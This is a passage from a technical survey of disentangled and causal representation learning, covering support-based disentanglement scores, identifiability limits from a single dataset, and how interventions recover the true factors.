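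A grid like this is easy to correct with a few labels. Träuble and colleagues identified the two latents involved, fitted a linear regression from them to the two factors, and replaced the latents with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score on Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. The linear correction can fail for factors without a natural order, such as colour, or when the correlation involves more than two latents. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better, often giving perfect disentanglement scores even though the pairs preserved the correlation.

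### What the support reveals

Labels and pairs add information that ordinary observations lack. Wang and Jordan instead use what the causal definition implies about the support, which is the set of combinations of values that can occur, regardless of how common each one is.

Suppose that the latents $Z_1, \dots, Z_d$ do not affect one another and share only a confounder $J$. Once $J$ is known they are independent, so

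$$p(z_1, \dots, z_d) = \int p(j) \prod_{k=1}^{d} p(z_k \mid j)\, dj.$$

Wang and Jordan assume that every value a latent can take remains possible whatever the value of the confounder. For any combination of these values, every term in the product is then positive whatever the confounder's value, so the integral is positive and the combination can occur. The joint support is therefore the product of the individual supports, which is a rectangle for two latents that range over intervals, although confounding can make parts of it sparse.

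Under the same assumption, setting one latent to a value leaves the others with the same possible values as observing it at that value, though usually with different probabilities. Researchers can therefore check which values the other latents could take under an intervention without carrying it out.

Their positivity condition is stronger than this conclusion requires. Example A violates it because a job of type 0 never produces a cube, but all four combinations of shape and colour still occur, since either cartridge can be in the machine for any job.

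If positivity holds, the theorem rules out causal disentanglement when the support is not rectangular, but a rectangular support does not prove that the latents are causally disentangled. In Example B, every pair of values of $V_1$ and $V_2$ is possible, although $V_1$ affects $V_2$. The correlated Gaussian factors and their mixed latents both have the whole plane as their support, so we cannot distinguish them by their support.

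Bounded factors are more informative. In Wang and Jordan's example, $Z_1$ ranges over $[1, 2]$ and $Z_2$ over $[0, 2]$, with every combination possible. Consider the mixed latents

$$Z'_1 = Z_1 + Z_2, \qquad Z'_2 = Z_1 - Z_2.$$

If the sum is 4, both original values must be 2, so the difference is 0. If the sum is 1, the original values must be 1 and 0, so the difference is 1. If the sum is 2.5, the difference can be anything from −0.5 to 1.5. The mixed latents therefore fill a tilted rectangle, which covers only four ninths of the upright box defined by their separate ranges.

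Wang and Jordan's independence-of-support score (IOSS) measures how much of the box is missing. They rescale each latent to run from 0 to 1 and find the point of the box that is farthest from the support. For latents that range over intervals,

$$\text{IOSS}(Z) = \sup_{u \in [0,1]^d}\ \inf_{z \in \text{supp}(\bar Z)} \|u - z\|,$$

where $\bar Z$ denotes the rescaled latents. This is the Hausdorff distance between the support and the box. It is 0 for the original latents in the example and $\sqrt{2}/3 \approx 0.47$ for their sum and difference, however strongly the original latents are correlated. To estimate it from data, Wang and Jordan draw random points in the box and find the nearest encoded observation to each.

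They tested the score on subsets of four image datasets in which the true factors had correlations above 0.8. In each trial, they compared the score of the true factors with that of a version mixed by random polynomials. The table shows how often the true factors scored better.

| Score | MPI3D | SmallNORB | dSprites | Cars3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOSS | 99.8% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 89.2% |
| Total correlation | 85.8% | 7.0% | 16.2% | 9.0% |
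| Wasserstein dependency | 95.6% | 47.8% | 31.0% | 96.4% |
| IRS, using factor labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Total correlation and Wasserstein dependency both measure statistical dependence. On three of the datasets, total correlation usually gave the better score to the mixed version. IOSS came close to IRS without using labels. Adding IOSS as a penalty when training a VAE produced encoders with higher IRS than those from four standard methods, without noticeably reducing the likelihood.

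### Conditions for recovering the factors

Wang and Jordan also give conditions under which a rectangular support determines the latents up to permutation and elementwise transformation. They amended this theorem after other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version. The current version compares two representations $Z$ and $Z'$ of the same data, related by $Z = h(Z')$, and has four conditions:

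- Both representations fill closed, bounded boxes.
- The map $h$ is differentiable and invertible, and whether a coordinate of $Z$ depends on a coordinate of $Z'$ is the same throughout the box.
- Each coordinate of $Z$ is an invertible function of any single coordinate of $Z'$ that it depends on, when the others are fixed.
- The limits on each coordinate of $Z$ restrict $Z'$ in a way that the limits on the other coordinates do not already imply, at least over some range of values.

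The last three conditions are needed because mixed latents can also fill a box. Suppose two factors have the density $1 + 0.5\,(2g_1 - 1)(2g_2 - 1)$ on the unit square, which makes them weakly correlated, and consider the latents

$$Z_1 = G_1, \qquad Z_2 = G_2 - 0.5\,(2G_1 - 1)\,G_2(1 - G_2).$$

These latents fill the unit square too, and they are statistically independent. But if $G_2$ stays at 0.5 while $G_1$ goes from 0 to 1, $Z_2$ falls from 0.625 to 0.375. The theorem's second condition excludes this solution, because $Z_2$ depends on $G_1$ inside the square but not along the edges where $G_2$ is 0 or 1.

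When the true factors are unknown, nobody can check whether the map between them and the learned latents satisfies these conditions. A rectangular scatter plot of the latents is therefore evidence of disentanglement only if one also assumes that the encoder does not mix the factors in any of the ways the conditions exclude.

### Training for a factorised support

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) independently arrived at the same principle in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* by relaxing the assumption that factors are independent. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible. Their method, Hausdorff factorised support (HFS), requires all such pairs of values to be possible but doesn't specify how common they are.

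HFS considers latents two at a time. Within a batch of training images, it combines every observed value of one latent with every observed value of another. It then finds the combination farthest from any real image's pair of values, and adds up these distances over all pairs of latents:

$$\hat d = \sum_{i<j}\ \max_{u \in Z_i \times Z_j}\ \min_{z \in Z_{ij}}\ d(u, z),$$

where $Z_i$ is the set of values of latent $i$ in the batch and $Z_{ij}$ is the set of value pairs that occur together. An encoder could reduce this to zero by mapping every image to the same point, so HFS also requires accurate reconstruction.

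The requirement is easier to meet in a finite sample when it applies only to pairs of factors. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion joint combinations, but only 4,500 pairwise combinations. The pairwise requirement is also weaker. For example, if the third of three binary factors is 1 exactly when the other two differ, every pair of factors takes all four combinations of values, but only four of the eight possible triples occur.

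Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on datasets with different correlations and evaluated them on uncorrelated data. The next table gives median feature-importance scores on Shapes3D, as percentages. In the last column, one factor is correlated with all the others.

| Method | No correlation | 1 pair | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | Shared confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
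| HFS alone | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with HFS | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| β-TCVAE with HFS | 85.7 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 61.5 |

Adding HFS to the β-VAE improved its score in every column, by more than 60% in the last. HFS also made the factors easier to predict from the latents when the correlations changed between training and testing. But correlation still lowered scores considerably. With three correlated pairs, the β-VAE with HFS scored 47.9, about half its score on uncorrelated data. On dSprites, its score fell from 49.9 without correlation to 15.8 with a shared confounder.

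It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the correlated factors. HFS raised the β-VAE's score by nearly 30% even when no factors were correlated. Shapes3D has 15 pairs of factors, so when one pair is correlated, most of a change in the average can come from the other 14.

The experiments with correlated pairs used $\sigma = 0.1$ on factors scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the two factors rise together, a pair with the smallest value of one and the largest value of the other is $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, times as likely as a matching pair. Every combination was possible in theory, but the most extreme ones would never have appeared in the training data. The gains must therefore depend partly on something other than a visibly rectangular support. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they also rely on autoencoders' natural tendency to find the factors.

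### What happens when combinations are missing

Replacing independence with positivity allows any strength of correlation as long as every combination occurs. If some combinations never occur, a support-based criterion can favour the wrong latents. Suppose two factors run from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.2. Their support is a narrow band along the diagonal of the unit square, with an IOSS of 0.57. Their average and difference nearly fill the rectangle spanned by their ranges and have an IOSS of only 0.10. Minimising IOSS would therefore select the same kind of mixture as requiring independence.

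Wang and Jordan's example of rabbits and the sea is a case like this, because one corner of the box stays empty if no rabbit appears at sea. But that corner would also be empty if the photographer had never photographed a toy rabbit at sea. IRS has a related problem with perfectly correlated factors, even though it uses labels.

More data of the same kind does not help. Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, study this problem in materials science, where researchers may have measured two chemical elements separately but never together. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the amounts of the two elements. A prediction $g(x)$ and an alternative $g(x) + \lambda x_A x_B$ agree on every material that lacks at least one of the elements, but differ on every material that contains both. Sevi and Laulainen prove that the worst-case error on these unmeasured materials has a lower bound that does not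 shrink with the size of the dataset, even if $g$ is known exactly. Trained models may also agree on a wrong prediction, so their agreement does not show that the data determine the correct one.

An encoder is equally unconstrained on blue cubes if every cube in the training data is red. Sevi and Laulainen propose measuring some of the missing combinations. If the unknown interaction has $r$ parameters, $m$ well-chosen measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$ reduce the expected squared error to order $\sigma^2 r / m$. For the printer, this would mean making some blue cubes. Interventions can fill such gaps, and some recovery theorems also use how interventions change the support.

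Even when every combination of factor values is possible, a small sample can miss some of them, and for continuous latents this problem gets worse as the number of latents grows. With 1,000 points spread evenly over a unit square, a circle with a radius of 0.018 contains one point on average. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, a ball needs a radius of at least 0.46 to do the same. A perfectly disentangled encoder could therefore appear to have large gaps in its support, which is why Wang and Jordan compare estimated scores only between cases with the same number of observations and the same number of latents.

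A scatter plot alone does not show whether an empty region arises because the encoder mixes factors, one factor restricts another, a confounder rules out a combination, or the sample is too small.

### Assumptions about how factors affect the data

Some recent work reduces the reliance on the distribution of the factors by making assumptions about the mixing function. Simon and colleagues assume that different factors change the observation in orthogonal directions:

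$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial g_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial g_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

For images, this means that if we change one factor slightly, record the change in every pixel, and do the same for another factor, the two lists of changes have an inner product of zero. This condition holds, for example, when the factors affect different pixels. It fails for the brightness of a lamp and the shade of a painted wall, which can change the same pixels in the same direction.

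Orthogonality alone does not determine which factors to use. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy the orthogonality condition. To choose between them, they also assume that every combination of factor values is possible. On a rectangular field, this favours the horizontal and vertical coordinates, because the largest distances from the centre are possible only at the angles of the corners. On a circular field, the same assumption would favour distance and angle. The choice depends on the shape of the field, not on what moves the ball.

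Simon and colleagues prove that, under these two assumptions and some technical conditions on the mixing function, dependent factors are identifiable up to permutation and elementwise transformation. They call the second assumption a non-causal analogue of interventions. In their example, altitude and temperature count as separate factors because someone could heat a room on a mountain. But for the theorem to apply, the dataset would need to include such rooms, so readings from ordinary weather stations would not be enough.

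They tested the theorem by training 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models without the orthogonality constraint fitted the data but did not recover the factors. Those with the constraint often came close to perfect recovery, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The artificial data were built to satisfy both assumptions, so the experiment does not show how often real data satisfy them.

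Simon and colleagues ran a second experiment on dSprites and Shapes3D, where the factors are independent. They removed the part of the β-VAE that implicitly encourages orthogonality and kept the penalty for dependent latents. The feature-importance score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. This suggests that orthogonality accounts for much of the success usually credited to the independence penalty.

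Matthes and colleagues go further and define independence entirely by how factors act on the observed variables. Changing the distribution of the factors then doesn't affect whether they count as independent, even if it makes them statistically dependent. They prove identifiability under several such conditions, including ones based on sparsity, and some of their results allow non-invertible mixing functions. However, these results recover groups of latents and not necessarily each factor separately.

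*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a training method that combines latents from different images according to preset rules and requires the results to be valid. On Shapes3D, its feature-importance score was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs, using the same correlation strength as Roth and colleagues. The drop is much smaller than with HFS, although each score is an average of only three training runs. The method does not penalise correlation, but the preset rules have to suit the way the factors combine.

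### A definition based on information

Almudévar and Ortega avoid assumptions about the mixing function by defining disentanglement in terms of information. When shape and colour are correlated, even a perfect shape latent contains some information about colour, so they ask how much information about colour the latent adds once the shape is known.

They list four properties for a latent $Z_j$ that is meant to represent factor $G_i$. Once $G_i$ is known, $Z_j$ should carry no further information about the other factors or about irrelevant features such as shadows. Once $Z_j$ is known, the other latents should add nothing about $G_i$. Finally, the latents together should contain everything the observation reveals about $G_i$. Almudévar and Ortega combine these properties into two conditions:

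$$I(Z_j; X \mid G_i) = 0 \quad \text{(minimality)}, \qquad I(G_i; X \mid Z_j) = 0 \quad \text{(sufficiency)}.$$

A latent is minimal if it contains only information about its factor, and sufficient if it contains all the information about that factor. Minimality implies the first two properties, and sufficiency is equivalent to the last two. For a discrete factor that the observation determines, the sufficiency score is $I(G_i; Z_j)/H(G_i)$, the share of the factor's information that the latent contains.

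In a test with four artificial factors, only minimality and sufficiency gave a perfect latent the maximum score at every level of dependence. Almudévar and Ortega also compared how well different metrics predict the accuracy of a classifier trained on only one latent and 1,000 labelled examples. Sufficiency remained a good predictor as the factors became more dependent, while the other metrics became much worse.

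These conditions can also fail to detect a mistake when combinations are missing. In Example A, suppose a latent that equals the colour is treated as a latent for shape. Its minimality and sufficiency are both 0.53 at the original 10% fault rate and 0.92 at a 1% rate. With no faults, both are 1, so the mistake goes undetected, as it does with the consistency score.

The scores also require labels for the factors and binning of continuous variables, so they are unsuitable as training objectives in their current form and impractical for factors with many dimensions. However, like the consistency test of Shu and colleagues, the definition still works when one factor affects another. It does not require a causal graph, but without one it cannot be used to predict the effects of an intervention.

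## When factors cause one another: what can be recovered

Causal representation learning allows factors to affect one another, which Suter and colleagues' definition rules out. Research on causality had mostly started from variables already chosen and measured. Schölkopf and colleagues set out the programme in 2021, proposing to learn the variables from raw data such as images, together with the causal relations between them.

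### From fixed factors to fixed mechanisms

When factors can affect one another, intervening on one may change others. The rule $p(v_i \mid do(V_j = v_j)) = p(v_i)$ still holds when $V_i$ is not a descendant of $V_j$, that is, when $V_j does not affect it directly or through other variables. The rule generally fails for descendants, such as $V_2$ in Example B, but the mechanism $p(v_2 \mid v_1)$, which describes how $V_2$ responds to its cause, stays the same.

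In general, the joint distribution of the factors is a product of such mechanisms, one per factor:

$$p(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of $V_i$. An intervention on one factor replaces one term and leaves the rest alone. Schölkopf and colleagues call this product the causal or disentangled factorisation. Other ways of splitting up the same distribution are "entangled", because a change to one mechanism usually alters several of their terms.

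Suppose that in Example B the variance of $V_1$ rises from 1 to 4 and nothing else about the process changes:

| Distribution | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $p(v_1)$ | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 4 |
| $p(v_2 \mid v_1)$ | mean $v_1$, variance 1 | the same |
| $p(v_2)$ | mean 0, variance 2 | mean 0, variance 5 |
| $p(v_1 \mid v_2)$ | mean $0.5\,v_2$, variance 0.5 | mean $0.8\,v_2$, variance 0.8 |

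The product of the first two rows is the joint distribution, and so is the product of the last two. The change is confined to one term only in the causal order.

Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms, which they call the sparse mechanism shift. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, but temperature depends on altitude in much the same way in both countries. The hypothesis can fail, as it does between Austria and Kenya, where both the altitudes and the temperature at a given altitude differ. Where it holds, the change is sparse only in the right variables, so a learner can look for variables that make it sparse. If a finger moves and a cube falls as a result, many pixels change even though only one mechanism has changed.

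These models usually assume independent noise terms, so any common cause of two factors must itself be a factor. All the results that von Kügelgen and colleagues list in their comparison of the field rely on this assumption. They point out that one can always add the missing causes as factors, but with enough added, the observation may no longer determine all of them.

Example A already has this problem. If the job type were added as a third factor, two settings that differed only in job type would produce identical photographs, because the job type affects the photograph only through shape and colour. The mixing function would therefore not be invertible. A model without the job type needs an arrow between shape and colour to account for their correlation. If the arrow ran from shape to colour, the model would wrongly predict that 90% of the cubes come out red when an operator forces every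 job to be a cube. Suter and colleagues' definition therefore covers Example A but not Example B, while most of causal representation learning covers Example B but not Example A.

### The recovery target

The learner now has two things to find, an encoder $h$ that maps observations to latents and a causal graph $G$ over those latents. Von Kügelgen and colleagues count two solutions as equivalent if

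$$h_2 = P_{\pi^{-1}} \circ \phi \circ h_1 \quad \text{and} \quad G_2 = \pi(G_1).$$

Here $\phi$ applies a smooth function with a smooth inverse to each latent separately, $\pi$ is a reordering, and $P_{\pi^{-1}}$ is the matrix that applies this reordering to the latents. The same reordering must also apply to the graph. The factors can be identified from the data if every solution that fits the data is equivalent to the true solution, which consists of the inverse of the mixing function and the true graph.

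In Example B, the latents $Z_1 = V_2 + V_2^3$ and $Z_2 = -2V_1$ with the arrow $Z_2 \to Z_1$ are equivalent to the ground truth. The same latents with the arrow reversed are not, and neither are the latents $V_1$ and $V_2 - V_1$ with any graph.

Even unlimited interventional data cannot determine the order or scale of the factors. Suppose one researcher records $V_2$ and another records $Z_2 = 10\,V_2$. An experiment that gives $V_2$ a new random value with variance 1 gives $Z_2$ a new random value with variance 100. Both researchers describe the experiment as replacing one equation, and both predict the same observations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the general result that for every intervention on the true factors, there is an intervention on the same number of equivalent latents that produces the same data.

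When the mixing function is linear, the rescaling ambiguity can be reduced to one constant per latent. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) fix that constant by setting the largest entry in each row of the encoder's matrix to 1, a convention that makes the answer unique but doesn't recover the factor's real units.

If the graph has no arrows, any reordering of the factors satisfies the condition on the graph. The goal is then the same as in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover statistically independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore treat most earlier work on disentanglement as this special case.

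### Weaker targets

The available data often support less than this, and one fallback is to recover groups of factors. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe this block-level target as weaker but often more realistic. Each block of latents must be an invertible function of one block of factors, but the factors within a block may be mixed together. For the ball on a field, a block of two latents could hold the horizontal and vertical coordinates or the distance and angle from the centre. A robot that only needs to reach the ball could use either pair.

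Other targets keep one latent per factor but let it mix with some of the factor's causes. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) defines two versions for linear mixing functions. In the looser one, a latent may be a linear combination of its own factor and any of that factor's ancestors, the variables that affect it directly or indirectly. Of these ancestors, the stricter one allows only "surrounding" parents. A parent $V_j$ surrounds $V_i$ if it also directly affects everything that $V_i$ directly affects.

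Suppose altitude affects temperature and air pressure, which in turn affect air density. The table shows what each latent may contain.

| Factor | Full recovery | Up to surrounding parents | Up to ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | altitude | altitude | altitude |
| Temperature | temperature | temperature | temperature, altitude |
| Pressure | pressure | pressure | pressure, altitude |
| Density | density | density, temperature, pressure | all four |

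The rule for surrounding parents comes from checking which mixtures leave the graph unchanged. If we replace temperature with temperature plus a multiple of altitude, the equation for density must include altitude to undo the mixing, which adds an arrow from altitude to density. The true graph has no such arrow, so this mixture is ruled out. If we instead add a multiple of temperature to density, the arrows stay the same, because temperature is already a cause of density and no other equation uses density. Only the strength of the arrow from temperature to density changes.

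Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, prove that this ambiguity is hard to avoid. They study linear models whose noise terms are mostly non-Gaussian and all have different distributions. With at least as many sufficiently varied environments as factors, the graph can be identified exactly, but the factors only up to their surrounding parents. Soft interventions on one factor at a time cannot reduce this ambiguity, and the same limit applies to nonlinear models.

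Under less favourable assumptions, the learner may also fail to recover part of the graph. For linear models in which each factor receives one soft intervention, Squires and colleagues guarantee recovery of only the transitive closure, a graph with an arrow from each factor to all its descendants. In the weather example, this graph would have an extra arrow from altitude to density. The learner would know that altitude affects density but not whether it does so only through temperature and pressure.

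Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, describe all such cases with an "entanglement graph", which records which true factors depend on which latents. They call a model completely disentangled if the entanglement graph matches latents and factors one to one and the learned causal graph agrees with the true one after reordering. If every factor depends on every latent, the model is fully entangled. Anything in between is partially disentangled, which includes both a model that mixes only two of a hundred factors and a model that separates only two.

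### Why one dataset is not enough

A single set of observations, without interventions or further assumptions, is not enough to recover any of these targets. This problem was known before causal representation learning and arises even when the factors are independent. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ by more than the order and scale of the factors.

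One way to construct such a solution uses ranks. For any two continuous observed variables $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the brightness of two pixels, we can compute for each observation the share of cases with the same $X_1$ that have a lower $X_2$. This share is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $X_1$, so it is independent of $X_1$. Independence alone therefore cannot rule out a single pixel's brightness as one of the true sources.

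In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps mix every factor into every latent and leave the joint distribution unchanged. For two independent standard normal factors, a 30-degree rotation is one such map. For uniform factors, the map can convert each one to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. A decoder can undo any of these maps, so the data are not enough to determine which latents are the true ones. The theorem does not rule out success by methods whose built-in biases happen to suit the data. Across more than 12,000 trained models, though, Locatello and colleagues found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick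 out the good models without labels.

When factors affect one another, a further ambiguity appears. Each factor is a function of its causes and its noise term, so by substitution we can write all the factors as functions of the noise terms alone. In Example B this gives $V_1 = U_1$ and $V_2 = U_1 + U_2$, and the observation becomes

$$X = f(V_1, V_2) = f(U_1,\ U_1 + U_2).$$

An encoder that outputs $V_1$ and $V_2 - V_1$ fits the data exactly as well as one that outputs $V_1$ and $V_2$, because the decoder can add $V_1$ back to recover $V_2$. The first encoder's latents are the independent noise terms, so its causal graph has no arrows. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the "spurious ICA solution". The rank construction gives the same kind of solution, because the rank of $V_2$ among cases with the same $V_1$ depends only on $V_2 - V_1$.

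As with other correlated factors, a definition based on independence favors the wrong latents, here the noise terms. It does not pick them out uniquely, because they are standard normals and rotating the pair by any angle gives equally independent latents. A rotation by 45 degrees gives latents proportional to $V_2$ and $V_1 - V_2/2$, while at most other angles neither latent matches a factor.

Faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal discovery, does not exclude the spurious solution either. It requires the variables to have no independences beyond those the graph implies. In the spurious solution all the latents are independent, but its graph has no arrows and so implies all of these independences.

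A second environment may not help. Squires and colleagues give an example that is Example B with the sign of the effect reversed, so that $V_2 := -V_1 + U_2$. The observations are

$$X_1 = 2V_1 - 2V_2, \qquad X_2 = -V_1 + 2V_2.$$

In the second environment, an intervention cuts the variance of $V_1$ from 1 to 1/4. The variances of $X_1$ and $X_2$ fall from 20 and 13 to 8 and 6.25, and their covariance goes from −16 to −7. A spurious model with latents $V_1$ and $U_2 = V_1 + V_2$, and mixing $X_1 = 4V_1 - 2U_2$ and $X_2 = -3V_1 + 2U_2$, gives the same variances and covariance in both environments, but has no arrow between its latents. An intervention that changed only the distribution of $U_2$ would not distinguish the two models. A perfect intervention on $V_2$ could, because it would make $V_1$ and $U_2$ correlated.

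### Dependent latents and the name "disentanglement"

In Example B, full recovery yields two latents with a correlation of about 0.71 (if the scales are linear), and an intervention on the first factor moves both. Squires and colleagues still call such latents disentangled because the variables are "causally autonomous", meaning that someone can intervene on each one separately. Their example is a picture of a bathroom, where a sink and a mirror tend to appear together but are clearly separate things.

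A sink does not cause a mirror, so this example does not settle whether the word "disentangled" still fits when one factor causes the other. Causal representation learning drops Suter and colleagues' condition on the data-generating process but keeps the core of their condition on the encoder, that each latent should depend on only one factor. A temperature latent that changes with altitude can still meet this condition, because the temperature itself has changed. The word therefore suits the encoder, as long as it is not taken to mean that the factors are unconnected.

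A harder objection is that the noise terms could be the factors instead, since they also describe the process completely and $U_2$ can change without $V_1$. Von Kügelgen and colleagues answer that causal variables are the ones on which interventions are defined. Setting a heater to 20 degrees fixes the temperature $V_2$, not the altitude-corrected temperature $U_2$. Expressed through the noise terms, the same action would make $U_2$ depend on the altitude $V_1$, because $U_2$ would have to offset the altitude's contribution. This is a good reason to prefer $V_2$ if actions like setting a heater are the ones that matter, but it also means that the target is undefined until someone decides which actions count as interventions on a single factor.

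### What recovery preserves

Because the scale of each latent is arbitrary, a recovered model cannot predict the effect of an action in real units. It can show that raising altitude affects temperature, but not by how many degrees. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore looked for quantities that do not depend on scale. One is the strength of an arrow, which they measure by cutting it. To cut the arrow from $V_i$ to $V_j$, feed the mechanism of $V_j$ an independent copy of $V_i$ in place of $V_i$ itself. The causal influence is the KL divergence between the original distribution and the one after the cut:

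$$\mathfrak{C}_{i \to j} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, P^{\,i \to j}\big).$$

They prove that every equivalent solution gives the same value. In Example B, cutting the only arrow makes the two factors independent, so the influence equals their mutual information, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ nats. Under the soft intervention $V_2 := 0.5\,V_1 + U_2$, the influence falls to 0.11 nats. A scientist who had recovered the factors on unknown scales could therefore still see that the arrow had weakened between the two experiments, but one who had recovered the spurious solution could not, because that solution has no arrow.

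The weaker targets do not preserve this quantity. $V_1$ surrounds $V_2$ in Example B, because $V_2$ affects nothing further, so a latent $V_2 + cV_1$ is acceptable up to surrounding parents as long as the arrow does not vanish. The influence of $V_1$ on this latent is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(1 + (1 + c)^2\big),$$

which is 0.80 for $c = 1$ and 0.005 for $c = -0.9$. At $c = -2$ it returns to the correct 0.35, but raising $V_1$ now lowers the latent. The graph is right in all three cases, while the strength of the arrow, and even its sign relative to the true factor, depends on which solution the training happened to find. Knowledge of what lies downstream of what is more robust, and survives even when only the transitive closure of the graph is recoverable.

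## How interventions single out the true factors

We cannot tell from a single dataset whether a latent tracks temperature or temperature corrected for altitude, but we can if we have several datasets from different interventions on the same system. The mixing function and most of the causal mechanisms are the same in every environment, so they cancel when we compare two environments, leaving only the mechanism that changed.

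### The density-ratio argument

Take a smooth, invertible mixing function $f$ and two environments with different perfect interventions on the same factor $V_i$. The first intervention gives $V_i$ the density $a(v_i)$ and the second gives it the density $b(v_i)$. In the first environment, an observation $x$ has the density

$$p_a(x) = \frac{a(v_i)}{|\det J_f(v)|} \prod_{j \neq i} p(v_j \mid \mathrm{pa}_j), \qquad v = f^{-1}(x),$$

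where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the mixing function. Its determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $v$, which spreads the same probability over a larger volume. (If there are more pixels than factors, a similar volume term takes its place.) The density in the second environment is the same except that $b$ replaces $a$. Dividing one by the other therefore gives

$$\ln \frac{p_a(x)}{p_b(x)} = \ln \frac{a(v_i)}{b(v_i)}.$$

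We can estimate the left side from data without knowing the mixing function, the causal graph or the other mechanisms. The right side depends on a single factor.

A classifier is enough for the estimate. Suppose the interventions draw $V_i$ from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The log-ratio is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(v_i - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_i^2 = v_i - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

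If we train an ideal classifier to tell the two environments apart, using equal numbers of photographs from each, its log-odds for the first environment are $v_i - \tfrac{1}{2}$. A photograph with $v_i = 2$ gets log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 82%. The classifier thus computes the factor, although nobody has labelled any photograph with the factor's value.

It remains to show that a model fitted to these data cannot use other latents. Suppose a second model with latents $Z$ also fits both environments and treats them as perfect interventions on one of its latents, $Z_k$, with densities $\hat a$ and $\hat b$. Let $\psi$ be the map from its latents to the true factors, and write $r$ for $\ln(a/b)$. Both models must give the same ratio for every observation, so

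$$\ln \frac{\hat a(z_k)}{\hat b(z_k)} = r\big(\psi_i(z)\big).$$

Now differentiate with respect to any other latent $z_l$. The left side does not contain $z_l$, so

$$0 = r'\big(\psi_i(z)\big)\, \frac{\partial \psi_i}{\partial z_l}(z).$$

If $r'$ is never zero, the second term must be zero everywhere, so $V_i$ depends on $Z_k$ alone. Because $\psi$ is invertible, two factors cannot share a latent. Repeating the argument for every factor therefore matches each one with its own latent, which recovers the factors up to permutation and elementwise transformation.

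Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this argument for any number of factors. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) find that many other identifiability proofs rely on the same log-ratios, including those for nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables. They prove that two models agree on all the observed environments exactly when a map between their latents matches the densities in one reference environment and preserves the log-ratio of every other environment's density to the reference density. The individual identifiability theorems differ in how they show that only harmless maps preserve these ratios.

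The condition on $r'$ requires the two interventions to be different enough. If $a$ and $b$ are equal over some range of values, the ratio is constant there and carries no information about the factor. If this happens for more than one factor, the latents can mix those factors within the affected region without changing the data. The condition can fail at isolated points without affecting the result. For example, with variances of 1 and 4 and means of 0, the log-ratio is $\ln 2 - \tfrac{3}{8}v_i^2$, whose slope is zero only at $v_i = 0$. The classifier cannot distinguish 2 from −2, but the derivative argument works everywhere except at zero, and continuity extends the result to that point. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that a condition of this kind is necessary even if the learner already knows the causal graph.

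### Confounders and missing combinations

The cancellation also works when a hidden confounder makes the factors correlated. In Example A, suppose an operator chooses each object's colour at random, making 80% of the objects red in one batch and 50% in another. The job type still determines the shape but no longer affects the colour. The log-ratio between the batches is therefore $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ for every red object and $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$ for every blue one, whatever its shape.

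This result holds regardless of the original correlation. Even if the printer had never produced a blue cube on its own, random colouring would produce some. Two perfect interventions on a factor therefore provide the combinations whose absence made the support-based methods fail, and separate the factor from the others without any assumption about why they were correlated. Most theorems in this field still exclude hidden confounders, because they are also meant to recover the causal graph or because they rely on comparing an intervention with undisturbed data, in which the confounder still affects the factors.

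### Perfect and soft interventions in Example B

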